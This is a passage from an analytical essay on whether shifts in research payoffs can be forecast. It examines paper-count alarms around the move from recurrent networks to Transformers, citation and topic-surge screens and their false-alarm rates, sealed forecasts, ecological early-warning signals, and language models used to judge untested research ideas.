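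The adoption signal set off the language alarm, because the share of papers assuming recurrence *rose*. That share had averaged about 20 percent over the baseline period. In the first quarter of 2016, it reached 62 percent of the 97 papers to which the question applied. The contestation and stress signals, which would have indicated trouble for recurrence, moved in the expected direction but never crossed the threshold.

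A reader in early 2016 would surely have concluded, correctly, that recurrent networks were winning. *Deep Learning for NLP Best Practices* (2017), a guide that was online about a month after the Transformer paper, mentions a running joke that an LSTM with attention would get the best result on any task. It says this had been true for the past two years, though the field was slowly moving on. Anyone who gave up recurrent networks because of the alarm would have done so while those networks were still producing good results.

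A very high share could have been some warning in itself, since a method that most of a field already uses has less room to spread, and the easy improvements may soon run out. But a method can stay dominant for a long time. Deep convolutional networks went from none of the vision papers in 2010 to about 79 percent in 2019. A warning based on rising reliance on them would probably have come several years before Transformers became competitive in image recognition.

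No one could have known in early 2016 that the share had peaked, because the peak is obvious only when the later decline is included. The 95 percent intervals for three successive quarters, starting in late 2015, were 50 to 70 percent, 52 to 71 percent and 48 to 62 percent. They overlap so much that the share might have just levelled off.

The alarm may have responded to an earlier shift. Many of the first papers in the collection used statistical methods from before neural networks became popular, and recurrent networks were replacing those methods during the baseline period. If that shift triggered the alarm, the method detected the arrival of recurrent networks, by coincidence shortly before their decline. A reader in 2016 would have correctly concluded from the alarm that something unusual was happening, but would have been misled about the direction of the change.

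### Moving the threshold

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues checked whether the language alarm depended on their particular rule by trying 108 versions of it, combining three baseline periods, four thresholds, three smoothing widths and three minimum durations for a high signal. About 80 versions (74 percent) produced an alarm, always between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, which is five to nine quarters before the Transformer paper. The versions that produced no alarm were among the strictest.

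The range of alarm dates is less reassuring than it looks, because each end falls just after a baseline period ended. The shortest baseline covered 2013 and 2014, so the earliest possible alarm was in the first quarter of 2015. The longest ran through 2015, which moved the earliest possible alarm to the first quarter of 2016. Adoption was climbing throughout, and the alarm date seems to depend heavily on when the baseline ended. With a baseline that ran through 2016, the same rule could not have given an alarm until 2017.

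The vision case may have the same problem. If its baseline also covered the first three years of data, that baseline ended in December 2012, two months after AlexNet's victory. The rule then could not have fired before AlexNet, whatever the abstracts contained, so the lack of an earlier signal would be little help in judging whether vision researchers had begun to lose faith in their methods.

Someone running the monitor live would also have had to wait for the second high quarter to confirm the alarm. In language, that confirmation would have come in July 2016 at the earliest, about eleven months before the Transformer paper, which would still have been enough time to finish a project or two.

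### Where hindsight gets in

The largest source of hindsight is the choice of cases. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues picked two shifts they already knew had happened, and they acknowledge that this is selection on the outcome. Two successes cannot show how often the same signals rise without a shift. Measuring that would require screening many topics at once.

Hindsight also enters through the labels, because GPT-4o mini was trained on text written long after 2017. That text covers the weaknesses of recurrent networks, so the model may be more likely to flag a complaint about them in a 2015 abstract than a reader in 2015 would have been. The instructions forbade outside knowledge and required a word-for-word quotation to support each judgement. An audit of 38 positive labels in the language set found that all had support. The model therefore did not invent evidence for those labels, but it could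 still have given genuine sentences more weight than they deserved at the time.

Two people labelled about 100 of the language abstracts without seeing the model's answers. They agreed 92 percent of the time on papers that both considered relevant, and the majority label from a panel of language models matched the final human label on 88 percent of such papers. The labels therefore seem fairly accurate, but the human readers, like the language models, already knew how the field later developed. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues propose repeating the work with a model whose knowledge cutoff predates the papers it reads.

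Choosing to ask about recurrence is a less obvious kind of hindsight. In 2013 a monitor could have followed many assumptions, such as the value of grammatical analysis or of hand-built dictionaries, and nobody knew which would matter. To see whether recurrence would stand out, the researchers asked a model, without mentioning recurrence, to list each paper's assumptions, then grouped the answers. One of the 16 groups concerned recurrence, but it was only the eleventh largest, so an observer without hindsight could easily have overlooked it.

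Still, tracking an old assumption has an advantage over looking for a new idea. In 2013, anyone could have checked whether a paper relied on recurrence without knowing what might replace it, but nobody could have known to search for "transformer" because the word did not yet have its machine-learning meaning. The method therefore suits forecasts that a direction will decline, which are easier to make than forecasts of what will rise. It also outperformed several automatic alternatives that measured unusual wording or tried to predict disruption from the text, none of which raised an alarm for the language shift.

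### Kuhn's anomalies and the papers before the Transformer

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn gave a reason to expect signs of trouble before a shift. He argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm and occasionally run into anomalies, results the paradigm gave them no reason to expect. If important anomalies persist, the field may enter a crisis, in which scientists voice discontent, argue about fundamentals and try out many rival versions of the theory. A forecaster who accepts this account would look for growing contestation and stress, the two signals that stayed below the threshold in language.

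Anomalies are hard to use for forecasting because most of them never lead to a new paradigm. Kuhn gives the example of the Moon's orbit. For decades, Newton's theory seemed to get part of the Moon's motion wrong by half. Some proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the calculations. A discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, however, took general relativity to explain. An astronomer of the time could not have told from the size of the discrepancies which one would lead to a replacement for Newton's theory.

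Recurrent translation systems also showed an anomaly by 2014, getting much worse as sentences grew longer. They compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was the bottleneck. They added *attention*, which lets the system look back at the whole original sentence and give more weight to the words most relevant to the next word of the translation. This raised the BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8, and the best version showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more.

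In Kuhn's terms, attention had solved the puzzle and rescued the paradigm. The improved system was still recurrent and made recurrent networks more attractive, so in 2014 the paper was better evidence for recurrence than against it. But it also introduced the main component of the design that later replaced recurrent networks.

A much clearer precursor came in June 2016, after the quarter in which the adoption alarm went off. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented a system that used attention and no recurrence. The system decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It got 86.3 percent right, the same as the best LSTM-based system, with 382,000 parameters instead of 3.4 million. A version that also used attention within each sentence reached 86.8 percent. Without recurrence, the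 system could process all the words in parallel, which suits GPUs.

Parikh and colleagues limited their conclusion to "at least for this task". Their basic system ignored word order, and neither it nor the extended version distinguished horses pulling a carriage from horses riding in one. A careful reader could have accepted every result and still expected translation, which depends much more on word order, to need recurrence. Convolution was also a possible replacement for recurrence. In May 2017, researchers at Facebook published a convolutional translation system that outperformed the leading recurrent ones.

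One of the paper's co-authors, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, suspected that attention alone could beat recurrent networks more generally. Others doubted it, including his father, who also worked on language technology. A year later, Uszkoreit co-wrote the Transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It reported 28.4 BLEU for English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the previous best, with much less training time.

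The 2016 paper was therefore a better warning than the adoption alarm, because it pointed in the right direction and identified the component that would become dominant. It gave an outside reader a year's notice. But the reader would have had to pick it out from all the other 2016 papers reporting promising alternatives, and no one has counted how many of those led nowhere.

### Citation patterns before biomedical breakthroughs

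Davis, Busse and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) studied a larger set of past successes and found earlier signs. In *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (2025), they report a citation pattern that appears up to twelve years before a breakthrough. They used *co-citation*, which links two papers when later papers cite both. Papers on the same topic form dense clusters in such a network.

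*Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026) describes the method. The researchers built a separate network for each year from 1981 to 2017, leaving out all later papers, and followed the clusters from year to year as they grew, merged and split. They then compared topics that had led to prizewinning breakthroughs with the rest. The best single indicator was the share of papers in a cluster that were new since the previous year. Breakthrough topics also had more papers with unusually high citation rates.

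Willis, who co-wrote the study, explains in *Making Our Own Luck* that the researchers developed the pattern from 21 known breakthroughs and found it an average of five years before the discovery. When they applied it to data from 1994 to 1997, it flagged 18 of roughly 50,000 topics, and they traced 17 of these to a later breakthrough. The exception was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew because it raised the risk of heart problems.

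The disruption index, CD₅, depends on how a paper is cited after it is published, whereas Davis and colleagues look at citations among papers that already exist. A citation-based signal can therefore come before a breakthrough, as long as a growing topic does too.

How far ahead the signal comes depends on what counts as the breakthrough. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, in 1994, and three papers showed what the hormone does in 1995. The signal appeared in the data for 1996. Willis counts this as recognising a breakthrough early, and the signal came 14 years before Friedman shared a Lasker Award for the work. But it came after the discovery, and consisted of other scientists rushing to study it.

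Some of the other successes are open to similar doubts. Frances Arnold carried out the first directed evolution of an enzyme in 1993, before the test period began. Sequencing the human genome had been an international project with public funding since 1990, so funders would have learned little from seeing it on the list in the mid-1990s. Super-resolution microscopy is a stronger case. In 1994, Stefan Hell proposed a way past the resolution limit of ordinary light microscopes, but he did not fully demonstrate it until 2000.

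The researchers also judged the outcomes themselves, knowing what had become famous, and a broad topic followed for twenty years has many chances to produce something important. In replies to readers published by the Good Science Project, Willis cites a more recent success. The method used 2016 data to flag OCT angiography, a technique for imaging blood vessels in the eye, and three of the technique's developers received a Lasker Award in 2023. However, they received it for inventing OCT, the underlying imaging method, which dates from 1991.

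Willis suggests that the signal works because scientists "vote with their feet" when they see a promising advance. The adoption alarm in language processing also recorded researchers crowding into a topic, but Ustyuzhanin and colleagues took the crowding as an early sign that the dominant method would fall, while Davis and colleagues take it as a sign that the topic will succeed. If applied to language processing in 2016, the NIH method might well have flagged recurrent translation with attention as a topic about to produce a breakthrough. That would have been correct, since the Transformer came out of that research. But a funder who responded by paying for better recurrent networks would have backed the part of the topic that the Transformer was about to replace.

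## How many false alarms does a forward-looking screen raise?

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues studied only two known shifts, but counting false alarms requires applying one fixed rule to every topic, including those where no shift followed. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) did this with 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025.

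### A rule applied to 223 topics

Khanbayov and Kurban extracted keywords from the papers with software and counted how many papers each topic had per year. Their screen flags a topic that meets four criteria:

- *Recency*: the topic first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- *Acceleration*: its paper count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- *Spread*: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
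- *Scale*: it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

The test applied the screen, with thresholds set on data from 2017 to 2021, to the 223 topics that had at least 10 papers in 2022. A topic counted as having surged if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
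| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The precision is 19/71, or 27 percent, and the recall is 19/30, or 63 percent. Of the 223 topics, 30 surged, a base rate of 13.5 percent, so flagged topics were about twice as likely to surge as the average topic. A random pick of 71 topics would have included about 10 that surged, and 19 is too many to attribute to luck. With only 71 flags, the 95 percent interval for precision runs from about 18 to 38 percent, even assuming that the topics are independent. Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking of topics has separate entries for "diffusion model" and "diffusion models", so a single surge could count as more than one hit.

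The screen classified 160 of the 223 topics correctly, or 72 percent. Predicting that no topic would surge would have been correct for 87 percent of them, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of how well a screen foresees rare events.

Most false alarms were topics that were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. Federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, and so did causal inference. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded behaviour instead of its own trial and error, reached only 1.6 times its 2022 count. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), a separate analysis of papers, lists offline reinforcement learning among the five topics that declined most between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024.

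The misses included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both failed the recency criterion because they had appeared in the data before 2020. This is a serious weakness in a screen for shifts in research payoffs, because old methods sometimes start to produce better results. Researchers had been publishing on neural networks for decades before AlexNet, so the same criterion would probably have excluded that topic.

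### A growing field and a late start

Khanbayov and Kurban's measure of a surge depends on how fast the whole field is growing, although they defined it relative to a topic's own 2022 count to avoid this. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, 2.3 times as many, so a topic could reach the threefold mark by raising its share of papers by about a third. Federated learning and causal inference barely outgrew the field. If the field had stopped growing, a topic would have had to triple its share, and far fewer would have done so. The base rate of 13.5 percent therefore applies to a period of very fast growth.

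The screen's design also relied on some hindsight. The thresholds came from the early data, but Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria after looking at five famous cases. The cases included large language models, which surged from 2023, and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of rendering scenes that emerged at these conferences in 2024. Both surges fall within the test period. A screen designed in 2021 would probably have done somewhat worse.

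The lead time is also shorter than it looks. Researchers submit papers months before a conference, so they had already written some of the 2023 papers by the time anyone could have counted the 2022 ones. Flagging a topic that surged in 2023 was therefore closer to detecting the surge than to foreseeing it.

The screen flags 126 topics in the 2025 data. If its precision stays at 27 percent, about 34 of them will surge by 2028. The table lists five of the topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight, with the number of papers each would need in one year to count as a surge under the same rule.

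| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 300 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (models that look up documents before answering) | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Language-model agents | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| World models (learned simulations of an environment) | 10 | 40 | 120 |

Khanbayov and Kurban's own forecasts do not always match this rule. They expect at least 500 papers a year on reasoning by 2026 or 2027, but exactly 500 would still count as a false alarm under the rule.

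It is too early to judge the flags from the 2026 proceedings, and nobody seems to have repeated the count for all five conferences. ICLR, one of the five, accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 the year before, so a topic with a constant share would have grown by 45 percent. None of the flagged topics is among the eight most common keywords in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, but this is hardly evidence against the flags, because the eighth keyword had 329 papers, more than most of these topics need across all five conferences. The most common keyword, "Large Language Models", rose from 488 papers in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* to 1,053, but that topic had already surged.

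Workshop programmes suggest that interest in the flagged topics has at least lasted. ICLR held workshops on agentic systems and on reasoning in 2026, and NeurIPS (2026), another of the five conferences, lists one on world modelling. But people propose workshops on topics that are already popular, so these workshops do not show that any topic is on course to triple.

### What happens when the event is rare

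Topics that triple their paper count are fairly common. Shifts as large as the move to Transformers are much rarer, and rarity alone can ruin a screen's precision. If r is the recall, b the base rate, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of non-events that the screen flags, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

In Khanbayov and Kurban's test, the false-alarm rate f was 52/193, or 27 percent. Suppose that rate and the recall stay the same, but only 1 percent of topics have the event. Among 10,000 topics, 100 then have the event, and the screen flags 63 of them. It also flags 27 percent of the other 9,900, producing about 2,670 false alarms. Its precision is 63 out of roughly 2,730, or 2.3 percent.

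| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 11% | 8 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 425 |

At a base rate of 1 percent, half the flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell from 27 percent to about 0.6 percent with no loss of recall. Whether a low-precision warning is still worth having depends on the resources needed to act on it.

The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called FUSE, which looked for emerging technologies in scientific papers and patents. It measured performance with the *critical success index*, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Correct rejections do not count, so a screen cannot improve its score by dismissing thousands of hopeless topics. According to *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026), the target was 25 percent, and in 2020 Richard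 Klavans and colleagues exceeded it in six of nine scientific domains with forecasts three years ahead. Khanbayov and Kurban's screen scores 19/82, or 23 percent, just below the target. At a base rate of 1 percent, it would score about 2 percent.

AUGUR reached much higher precision on an easier task. Angelo Salatino, Francesco Osborne and Enrico Motta built it in 2018 to forecast new computer science topics before they had names. It looks for existing topics whose researchers are collaborating at a growing pace, on the theory that a new topic may come out of the combination. Gracia reports that precision reached 86 percent and recall 76 percent in the best early years of a test covering 2000 to 2011, with lower figures later. But a topic counted as new once it had five publications, a much lower bar than a shift in research payoffs. AUGUR also predicts only which existing topics a new one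 will come from. This avoids Popper's problem of having to describe a discovery in advance, but researchers still have to work out what the new topic will be.

### Reading an AUC of 0.95

In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) built a network for each year, linking two research concepts if enough papers involved both. They then trained a model to predict which pairs would be linked one to five years later. Its AUC was between 0.954 and 0.967 (a perfect score is 1) in all four fields they tried: quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants.

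The AUC here is the chance that a random linked pair scores higher than a random unlinked one. It does not depend on how many pairs of each kind there are, so it isn't enough to calculate precision. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of the two kinds of pair form bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 63 percent of the links, as Khanbayov and Kurban's screen does, then flags about 2.4 percent of the unlinked pairs, less than a tenth of that screen's false-alarm rate. If 500 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 concepts become linked, the model would find about 317 of them and raise about 11,700 false alarms, a precision of 2.6 percent.

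The real model may do better or worse than this. Maillart and colleagues report its accuracy and its errors in predicting how strong each link will be, but we can't calculate its precision from these either. They note that most possible pairs have no papers in common. This may explain why more than 85 percent of their one-year forecasts of link strength fall within 10 percent of the true value, even though the typical error for existing links is 57 percent. If the forecasts include pairs with no link before or after, the model can easily get those exactly right.

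The model also succeeds partly because existing links tend to persist. At the longer horizons, its most useful input is whether a link already exists, which helps predict which parts of a field will stay connected but is little help in predicting where a new connection will form. The forecasts of link strength deteriorated most in quantum computing and robotics, the two fastest-growing fields, because links there sometimes strengthened suddenly, and those jumps are the changes a forecaster of shifts would care about most.

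Despite the paper's title, the model predicts new links rather than breakthroughs. Maillart and colleagues regard these links as precursors, only some of which later become breakthroughs, and they leave it to later work to test whether the predicted links lead to influential papers.

### Bets sealed before the outcome

All of these tests are retrospective, so a researcher can adjust the rules after seeing the answers, even unintentionally. To prevent this, Gracia proposes a protocol in which the forecaster fixes the date of the data, the list of candidates, the rule for judging them and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the outcome. The forecast is always a list of twenty topics, because a longer list would catch more successes simply by including more topics.

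The forecaster then computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file, and records it with a date in the Bitcoin blockchain. When the forecaster reveals the list, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the list has not changed. This proves that the list existed by the recorded date, but not that its forecasts are accurate.

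Gracia applied the protocol to a detector for biomedical topics in PubMed, a database of about 40 million records. A topic counts as a success if, three years after the list's date, its yearly number of records is at least 100 and at least triple the number in the year before that date. It counts as a failure if the number has fallen by 30 percent or more. The lists for 2017 to 2022 have 120 places in total.

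| How the 120 places are filled | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| By fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| By burst detection, a published method that looks for sudden rises in activity | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the detector | 85 | 3 |

The detector found 47 times as many successes as a random draw from all topics, but only 3.2 times as many as a random draw from its own candidates. Before ranking anything, it discards most topics and keeps a pool in which about 22 percent succeed, compared with 1.4 percent of all tracked topics. Most of the improvement over chance thus comes from selecting the pool. Gracia judges the detector by the second, stricter comparison, which isolates how well it ranks the topics that remain.

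Rapid growth often means that a topic is near its peak, which helps to explain the false alarms in Khanbayov and Kurban's test. Topics picked for their growth alone (the row for fastest growth) were more than ten times as likely to succeed as random ones, but also more than four times as likely to shrink.

Gracia developed the detector on the same years that produced the 85 successes against 26.7, with the outcomes known, after trying 262 statistics and 1,320 pairs of them. To test how well such a search could do by luck, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and picked the best method each time. The highest score was 47, so luck in choosing among those methods does not explain the 85. Subtler forms of hindsight are harder to exclude. Gracia found that the validation of one revision had used data from after the forecast date, so the results for 2021 topics reflected the later decline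 in COVID-19 papers. Without those data, the revision's performance fell sharply.

The base rate also changed during the test. The share of all tracked topics that succeeded fell by half between the 2017 and 2022 lists, and the share that failed rose from 3.6 to 15.8 percent. Precision measured in one period may therefore not hold in the next, even if the screen works as well as before.

Outsiders cannot check the detector by rebuilding it, because Gracia has not published the method or the pool of candidates. Gracia also has a financial interest in Loxyn, the company that owns the detector and sells its lists. Six sealed bets are meant to make up for this. Five will be decided in early 2029 and one in early 2030, but only the last two bets use exactly the program that scored 85. The bet due in 2030 is the cleanest test, because Gracia sealed it three months after the date of its data and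 sealed the others more than a year after theirs. About 14 of the 20 topics should succeed if the detector is as good as the retrospective test suggests, compared with the four or five that the past rate suggests if it has no skill beyond choosing the pool.

Even the correct flags usually came after the NIH had awarded a grant naming the topic. The 85 successes include repeats and cover 63 distinct topic names. For 56 of these names, the grant came before the detector listed the topic, typically by almost five years. But the NIH funds so much that its grants had named most candidates, including those that failed. Of the candidates named in earlier grants, 20.8 percent succeeded, hardly more than the 20.2 percent among all candidates.

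Sealed tests can be much quicker when they predict an early outcome, such as a paper's first citations. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked new preprints partly by their authors' track records and checked which were among the most cited tenth soon after they appeared. In a sealed test on papers from September and October 2026, those with a confirmed author from its catalogue of established researchers were twice as likely to reach that tenth. Adding track records to a topic-only ranking raised the hit rate of the top-ranked papers by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for papers from May to August. The newer papers had less time to collect citations, which may account for part of the drop.

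### Warning signs borrowed from ecology

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that would work without any knowledge of the particular system. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues described the best-known one, *critical slowing down*. As a lake or a population approaches a tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest model, the distance from equilibrium follows

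x(t+1) = λ·x(t) + noise,

where λ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − λ². When λ is 0.5, this is 1.3 times the noise variance, and when λ is 0.9, it is 5.3 times. Successive values also become more alike. An observer could watch for both changes without knowing what causes them. In research, the equivalent might be a method whose share of papers starts to swing more widely and takes longer to return to normal.

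Researchers often tested these warning signs on systems that had collapsed, and in 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed that this is misleading. They simulated systems that could collapse only by chance, with no tipping point approaching. In the runs that ended in collapse, the signs appeared too often, because a system that collapses by chance first has to drift a long way in one direction, which looks much like slow recovery. They compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the share of collapses preceded by a signal with the share of signals followed by a collapse.

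*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviewed the field and found that some sudden shifts happen without critical slowing down and that some systems slow down without shifting. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested for signs of slowing down in honeybee colonies, including ones that survived. The paper's models of a colony do slow down before collapse, so the theory applies. But in simulated measurements, the signs became reliable only in very long series, such as 10,000 days, and a year of data was usually too short. In temperature records from real hives, the signs also appeared in surviving colonies and hardly helped to tell them from those that later died. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better warning.

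Research trends are a harder case than beehives. Khanbayov and Kurban had nine yearly counts per topic, far too few to measure a change in variance. The theory also assumes that conditions change gradually and push the system toward the tipping point. A successful new method is more like a sudden shock from outside, and Proverbio and colleagues point out that such shocks may come without any slowing down.

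### When papers surge and payoffs do not

Khanbayov and Kurban's screen and Gracia's detector both forecast how many papers researchers will write. Even a perfect forecast would not show which research will produce useful results, as capsule networks illustrate. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented a much-discussed version of this design in 2017. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents part of an object and properties such as its position and angle, and a procedure called routing determines which parts belong together. The aim was to recognise objects from new viewpoints, which ordinary convolutional networks do poorly.

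Capsule networks did excellently at first on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25 percent. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6 percent, while the best convolutional networks were below 4 percent. Hinton's reputation and the appeal of the idea helped bring about hundreds of further papers on capsules. In 2019 Inyoung Paik, Taeyeong Kwak and Injung Kim compared five routing procedures and found that they often did worse than setting the connections uniformly or at random. Convolutional networks kept their lead in image recognition until Transformers challenged them.

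A screen that flagged capsule networks in 2018 could have been right about the papers, but a laboratory that took the flag as a sign of high payoff would have been disappointed. Hooker suggests that capsules were held back because hardware could not run them efficiently, so the idea may still turn out to be better than its record. But the payoff was low for anyone choosing projects at the time, whatever the reason.

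Gracia found a similar gap in medicine. Among 109 drugs that survived and 16 that failed, the early strength of the detector's signal separated the two groups no better than chance (AUC 0.496). With only 16 failures, the margin is wide, from 0.35 to 0.65, but nothing suggests that drugs with a stronger early signal did better.

Payoffs can also rise without a surge in papers. Khanbayov and Kurban use reinforcement learning as their example of a topic that grew smoothly, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, while its share of all papers stayed close to 6 percent. During those years it became the source of large gains in language models. The Claude Sonnet models' scores, for example, rose while their pretraining loss barely changed. The screen could not have flagged reinforcement learning because it was far too old to meet the recency criterion and eventually too large to meet the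 scale criterion.

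## Can language models judge which research will pay before the results exist?

Counting papers shows which topics are growing but not which ideas work. A language model can read a description of an untested idea and predict its result, which is closer to what a laboratory needs to know. Since 2025 several groups have trained or tested models to judge research, and some of these models do well on research that resembles their training data. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on research from before a known structural break and tested it on research from after.

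### From chance to 77 percent

Wen and colleagues built their judge, which picks the better of two ideas, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had a language model summarise the ideas without the results, and people checked every test pair. They then trained GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 past pairs and let it search for papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 later pairs, the system picked the winner 77 percent of the time. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent, about the same as other leading models of the time.

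Wen and colleagues call the scores of models without fine-tuning no better than guessing, but those models may have some skill. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25 percent. If GPT-4.1 chose the same idea both times on 80 percent of the pairs, it was right on about 65 percent of those. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from more consistent answers.

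The comparison with human experts is much smaller. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language processing, with five voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the system on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval for the system runs from about 50 to 77 percent, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. The experts averaged only nine minutes per answer, but they had years of experience and still did no better than chance, which suggests that the task is hard.

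The system also judged 33 pairs of ideas that had never been online. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent, with an interval from about 47 to 78 percent. This is the cleanest evidence that it can judge unseen work, but it is weak, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models.

A language model used this way can only judge ideas that someone else has already proposed. In mid-2017, it could have compared a description of the Transformer with a recurrent network and predicted which would perform better. A correct prediction would have come weeks or months before the result and saved an experiment, but nobody could have used this method in 2015 to foresee such a design.

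### Stale knowledge or a weaker model?

Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, an older model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and its score rose only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. They suspect that both outdated knowledge and weaker general ability held it back, but their comparison cannot separate the two. The result is evidence that models used to judge research go out of date within a few years only if outdated knowledge was a cause.

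Tong and colleagues provide a better comparison, although their judges predict citations rather than benchmark results. They trained judges from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on papers up to 2024, then tested them on other papers from that period and on 904 pairs from 2025.

| Model behind the judge | Accuracy, papers up to 2024 | Accuracy, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76.6% | 68.8% |
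| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 82.7% | 83.1% |

The large older model beat the small newer one on papers from the training period but trailed it by 7 points on papers from 2025, which suggests that it lacked recent knowledge rather than ability. Its accuracy fell by 12 points in computer science and by less than 2 in physics, as one would expect if a judge's knowledge goes out of date sooner in faster-moving fields, but it also fell by almost 14 points in mathematics. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better on the 2025 papers than on the earlier ones.

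The newer models' advantage could also come from hindsight. Alibaba began releasing Qwen3 models in April 2025, so their training data may have included some of the test papers, or at least evidence of which topics were becoming popular that year. The score can't distinguish this from the benefit of more up-to-date knowledge, because both would raise it.

Neither comparison shows what happens at a break. A drop of 7 or 8 points looks like the ordinary decline in accuracy that comes as terms and baselines change. After a location shift, a judge would make many errors in the same direction, and an average over thousands of assorted pairs could easily hide them.

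### Training and testing on the same years

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained much smaller models on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Their best model, a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 without such training.

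They grouped the ideas on each leaderboard by year, then put about 80 percent of each group into the training set and the rest into the test set. This gives both sets similar dates, which is sensible for measuring whether a model has learned the task. But if a shift occurred in 2017, both sets would include pairs from 2018 in which Transformers beat recurrent networks. The model could get the test pairs right because it had already seen in training how the shift turned out. A high score therefore shows that the model can judge ideas within a regime it has examples from, but is little evidence that it could do so after the next shift.

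Mule and colleagues also built a separate test of 705 pairs, using papers from 2024 onward in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The model that had scored 77.1 percent scored 45.7 percent on this test, and the best variant scored 49.1 percent. Because inconsistent answers again counted as wrong, independent guesses would be expected to score only 25 percent, well below both results.

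The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because the new test changed both the field and the date. It also included pairs with close results, which the main test left out. GPT-5, which had not trained on the earlier pairs, fell from 61.1 to 46.0 percent, so the new pairs were probably harder. But the trained model also lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5, perhaps because what it had learned did not apply outside language processing or had gone out of date.

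Some of those lessons may have been crude. One variant's explanations for its choices often cited an idea as "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. Wen and colleagues checked whether their own system favored newer ideas and found it about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won.

### What newer models learn from experimental records

By late 2026, language models could predict fairly well how untested experiments would rank, without special training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predict how changes to an AI system, such as a new training method, would affect its performance. The researchers ran all 2,653 experiments themselves, so the model is unlikely to have seen the results. They compared the predicted and actual rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for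 a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Across five research settings, the correlation averaged 0.51 when the model had only descriptions and 0.77 when it could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

Records from other settings also raised the correlation, from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. Having records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models did better with records than the strongest did without them. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest reasoning effort.

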